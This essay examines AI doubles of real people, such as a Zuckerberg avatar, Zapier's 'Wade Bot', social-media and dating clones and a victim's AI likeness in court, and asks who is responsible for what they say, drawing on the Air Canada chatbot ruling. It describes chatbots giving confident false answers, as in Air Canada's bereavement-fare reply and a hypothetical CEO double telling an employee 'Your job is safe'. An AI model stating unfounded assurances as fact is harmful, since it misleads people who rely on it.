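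In Harvard Business School's online boot camp, students practise their pitches on video avatars of professors before they face a real investor. But when Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer who teaches more than 500 students a year, offered students meetings with his AI double, it "didn't go very well". He said, "They actually want to meet me."

Meta has a more ambitious aim for its double of Mark Zuckerberg. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* reported in April 2026 that the company was training a photorealistic character on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy. Zuckerberg was helping to train and test it. The character was at an early stage, but could eventually talk with employees and give them feedback so that they might feel more connected to him.

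Meanwhile, Zuckerberg was deciding how many of those employees to dismiss. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a January plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of people. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Hours before the first layoffs in May, Zuckerberg backed away from the full plan. The next day, with employees already in open revolt, Meta dismissed 10% of its staff but stopped planning a second round for November.

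Melissa Carr, in *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, describes a LinkedIn poll that asked people whether an AI version of their chief executive would make them feel more connected. Only 3% said yes, 68% said it would make them feel less connected, and 23% said it would depend on how the company used it. The poll was informal, its respondents chose to answer, and few of them had probably tried one, so the percentages are weak evidence. Carr's explanation is more useful. She thinks trust depends on employees believing they are dealing with a real person who makes real decisions.

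An experiment at the software company Zapier gives this some support. Choudhury (2024) and his colleagues trained a chatbot on the emails, Slack messages and public statements of Zapier's chief executive, Wade Foster. Foster and the "Wade Bot" both answered questions collected from 105 employees, and staff then tried to tell the answers apart. They identified the bot's answers correctly 59% of the time. Employees who had been there for at least three years did only slightly better than newer ones (62% versus 58%), according to Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025).

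Employees rated answers as less helpful when they believed the bot had written them, even if Foster had. This result alone could mean that they assumed weak answers came from a machine. A second study makes that explanation less likely. In it, 218 people in the United States rated answers in the style of company earnings calls. Answers labelled as AI got lower ratings whether they were real or generated.

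These results seem to conflict with the policy experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and colleagues, in which an AI label barely made a message less persuasive. One likely reason is that an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever makes it, while an answer from a chief executive is worth more partly because he can act on it.

Employees also see supervisors who send AI-written messages under their own names as less sincere. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% of employees considered supervisors sincere when AI had helped only a little, for example with grammar, compared with 40% to 52% when supervisors relied on it heavily.

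Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, asked what employees would miss if a clone took over some of their manager's work. They held six workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Each participant wrote a short story about a manager's AI clone, and the others responded as if they worked in that story. Participants saw some good uses. One manager imagined sending her clone to a meeting across time zones during a family emergency. A worker liked being able to leave the clone talking in the background, which he couldn't do with his boss.

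Workers objected most to clones in small or one-to-one meetings. One said that if a manager couldn't be bothered to work with him, "then why would I respect you?" Another said that people who want a promotion use weekly updates and casual chats with the boss to show what their work has achieved. She would lose that chance even in an office that considered clones polite, because a manager who wasn't in the meeting doesn't know what she said.

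A vice president and a junior employee disagreed about induction sessions for new staff. He had given the talk many times and thought a clone could do all the sessions because they were repetitive. She thought new employees, who hear the talk only once, needed a real person more than anyone.

Participants suggested that workers should have a protected right to "human-only" interactions, because many would not feel free to refuse the boss's clone. The workshops dealt with imagined clones, and all but two participants were 33 or younger. The results show which losses people expect, but people might mind them more or less after six months with an actual clone.

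### Friends, first dates and apologies

*Social Media Clones* compares the views of people who might use a clone with those of the friends who would have to talk to it. The researchers showed 14 social media users eight ideas for clones, including one that likes and comments on friends' posts and one that turns down invitations. They then used GPT-4 to build chatbots of six of the 14, based on 100 messages from each person. Each of the six recruited three friends, who talked to the clone for five minutes, knowing it was artificial.

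Ten of the 14 users liked the idea of keeping up with people with less effort. Six of the 18 friends said they would be displeased to deal with a friend's clone, since they would still be making the effort themselves. Their complaint is reasonable, because if a clone likes every holiday photo, you can no longer take a like to mean that your friend has seen the photo.

Close friends could sometimes catch the clone's mistakes. One asked for the worst film it had ever watched, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but he knew that the woman it was copying had never seen it. Participants who knew the person less well expected to rely more on the clone for their impression of that person. A stand-in is probably least insulting to acquaintances, but it can also mislead them most easily.

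People on a dating site don't yet owe each other their presence. MIT Media Lab's *Data-Driven AI Avatars for Valuation in Dating Scenarios* describes a pilot study that built a profile of each volunteer from their ChatGPT memories, LinkedIn activity, media habits and smartphone patterns. The researchers gave each profile a 3D avatar and a clone of the volunteer's voice. Participants tried a conventional dating profile, a dashboard of the person's data, and a conversation with the avatar.

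The avatar produced a stronger emotional connection but raised more doubts about authenticity and trust. Both the avatar and the dashboard gave participants a more accurate impression of the volunteer's personality than the conventional profile did. The project's summary doesn't include the number of participants, so these findings are only a first indication. The avatar also only had to improve on a few photos and a paragraph of text, whereas six months into a relationship it would be replacing a person.

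Research on AI-assisted personal messages suggests that Danaher and Nyholm are right about changing conventions, because people already disagree about what such help means. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) analysed users' accounts of getting help with romantic messages and found that partners who learned about it reacted negatively far more often than positively. One partner asked why the sender couldn't have put "even a LITTLE soul into the apology". In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), by contrast, most participants saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One participant almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to communicate with her.

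All the participants in that study had used AI for such advice, which may have made them more forgiving. The two cases also differ in that the mother seems to have used AI to try harder than she otherwise would have, while the man seems to have used it to avoid writing an apology.

### A dead man's statement in court

In May 2025, Christopher Pelkey's family played an Arizona judge a video of his AI likeness at the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot Pelkey dead in a road-rage incident in 2021. The figure had Pelkey's face and voice, explained that it was an AI recreation, and spoke to Horcasitas about forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote its words.

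The judge said he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness in it. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecution had requested. Horcasitas's lawyer suggested that an appeal court might have to consider whether the judge had relied on the video improperly.

Nobody could have demanded that Pelkey appear in person. The video arguably replaced his sister, who could have read the same words in her own name. The judge would then have heard what she believed her brother would have said. The video presented her belief in his voice, and its label didn't make clear that the forgiveness was her guess.

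The likeness gave a prepared speech and took no questions, so it was not a full stand-in. It was easy to tell who was responsible for its words, because Wales had written them. If the judge had questioned the likeness and a language model had composed the replies, nobody in the courtroom would have chosen the words.

### Who gets the blame

Philosophers call this kind of problem a responsibility gap. An autonomous system does something we would normally hold somebody responsible for. The system can't be responsible, because it is not a moral agent. Its makers and owners may not be responsible either, because they neither chose nor controlled the action. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether they need filling.

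Danaher and Nyholm think the gap may be easier to close for a stand-in than for other AI systems, because a stand-in is directly linked to a particular person. But this works only if that person is responsible for creating and using it. Foster could reasonably answer for a Wade Bot he had released to his staff, but Taylor Swift could not for a chatbot that a Meta employee had made without asking her.

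Sebastian Porsdam Mann and his colleagues describe a "credit-blame asymmetry" in the use of generative AI. People readily blame users for harmful output, because the users were careless, but give them little praise for good output, because they did little of the work. The same may be true for someone who releases a stand-in. If the Wade Bot gave an employee an idea that saved a big contract, Foster would have done little to earn the praise. If it advised her to break the company's rules on customer data, people would ask why he had released it.

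Foster told Harvard Business Review that when he uses AI to write a message, "I must stand by everything" in it. He can because he reads the message before he sends it, but he couldn't read every reply from a bot that talked to his staff. He disagreed with some of the experimental bot's answers, even though he could trace them to things he had once written. If Zapier released such a bot, he would want disclaimers so that employees didn't treat its replies as his directives.

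When researchers ask who should take the blame for a stand-in's behavior, people usually name someone. In *Social Media Clones*, the people who were copied all said they would take responsibility if their clone behaved badly, though they typically thought its developers should share the blame. But they can correct only the mistakes they hear about, and their friends said they usually wouldn't mention one unless it was serious and the friendship was close.

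In Hu and colleagues' workshops, people expected to be blamed at work for things they hadn't decided. A manager imagined coming back to find that he had "carried a lot of blame" for what his clone had said. A worker expected that she would probably be blamed if she revised something on the clone's advice and it backfired. Both could happen in the same company, and the worker would find it harder to dispute the blame.

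### What the Air Canada ruling suggests

Under the law of agency, someone who appoints an agent to act on their behalf is bound by what the agent does with their permission. They can also be bound by what the agent does without permission, if they led others to reasonably believe the agent had it. Suppose a firm tells its supplier that the office manager handles all orders, but privately forbids her to spend more than £5,000. If she orders desks for £8,000, the firm will probably have to pay, because the supplier could not have known about the limit.

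Software isn't a legal person, so it can't strictly be anyone's agent, but the reasoning behind agency law carries over fairly well. A company that tells its staff to ask the chief executive's double has led them to think that the double's answers carry some authority. This apparent permission can also outlast the real one. Caryn Marjorie had promoted the first CarynAI, so fans could reasonably have thought she still stood behind it after she sold the rights elsewhere. That would have been a good reason for her to tell them publicly that she didn't.

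After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this argument remarkable and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

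Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website and the chatbot's reply had linked to it. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Nothing suggests that he took the chatbot for a person, so users can be entitled to rely on a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

The ruling has limited reach because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. It found that Air Canada had been negligent in giving wrong information and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, roughly the difference in fares. It did not decide that a chatbot can make a contract. The case involved a company's anonymous assistant, so the ruling leaves open whether a person could be personally liable for a stand-in that uses their face and voice. If the stand-in is a chief executive's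 double, the company that runs it is the obvious one to sue.

### "Your job is safe"

Suppose Leah works for a company whose chief executive has a double like Allaire's. In April another firm offers her a job at £55,000 a year. She asks the double whether her team is at risk, and it replies, "Your job is safe." She turns the offer down. In June the company makes her redundant, and she needs six months to find similar work. She loses about half a year's pay at the salary she refused, or £27,500, less any redundancy payment.

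The double was probably guessing. If the company had given it the confidential redundancy plans, it might have revealed them to anyone who asked. Without them, it would have had only the chief executive's speeches and messages to go on, and these are usually optimistic. Even a double that knew the plans could have given staff a wrong answer. In April, Meta was still planning a second round of layoffs for November, but it called that round off around the time of the first one in May.

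Leah could argue that the company had promised to keep her on. Employees would expect a chief executive to be able to make such a promise, and the company had invited them to treat the double as a way of talking to him. But courts are often reluctant to treat a casual reassurance as a guarantee of employment, and in most of the United States employers can dismiss people without giving a reason.

She could instead argue, as Moffatt did, that the company carelessly gave her false information and that she lost money by relying on it. Her chances would depend on what the company had already decided. Air Canada's chatbot misstated a policy that existed at the time. If Leah's team was already on a redundancy list in April, the double misstated an existing plan in much the same way. If the company made the decision in May, the double only made a bad prediction, for which people can rarely recover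 damages.

The company would point to any disclaimer, and an on-screen warning that the double can't make commitments would weaken Leah's claim that she was right to rely on it. But the warning would give her less reason to use the double, so a company that wants its staff to take the double seriously has a motive to keep the warning small. Leah would also need proof of what the double said. Moffatt had a screenshot, but an employee who spoke to the double aloud might have to ask her former employer for the transcript.

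Whatever a court decided, the chief executive would owe Leah an explanation. He approved a system that answers questions about people's jobs in his voice, and he could have foreseen that someone would ask this one. He can't fairly blame the software, or blame Leah for believing it.

The company could avoid much of this by having the double refuse questions about redundancy, pay and discipline, and pass them to a named person who has to reply within, say, two days. One manager in the workshops imagined a similar arrangement, in which her clone would answer within limits she had approved and alert her when a decision needed her authority. The person who replied to Leah might only have been able to say that nobody had decided yet, but she would then probably have taken the other job.
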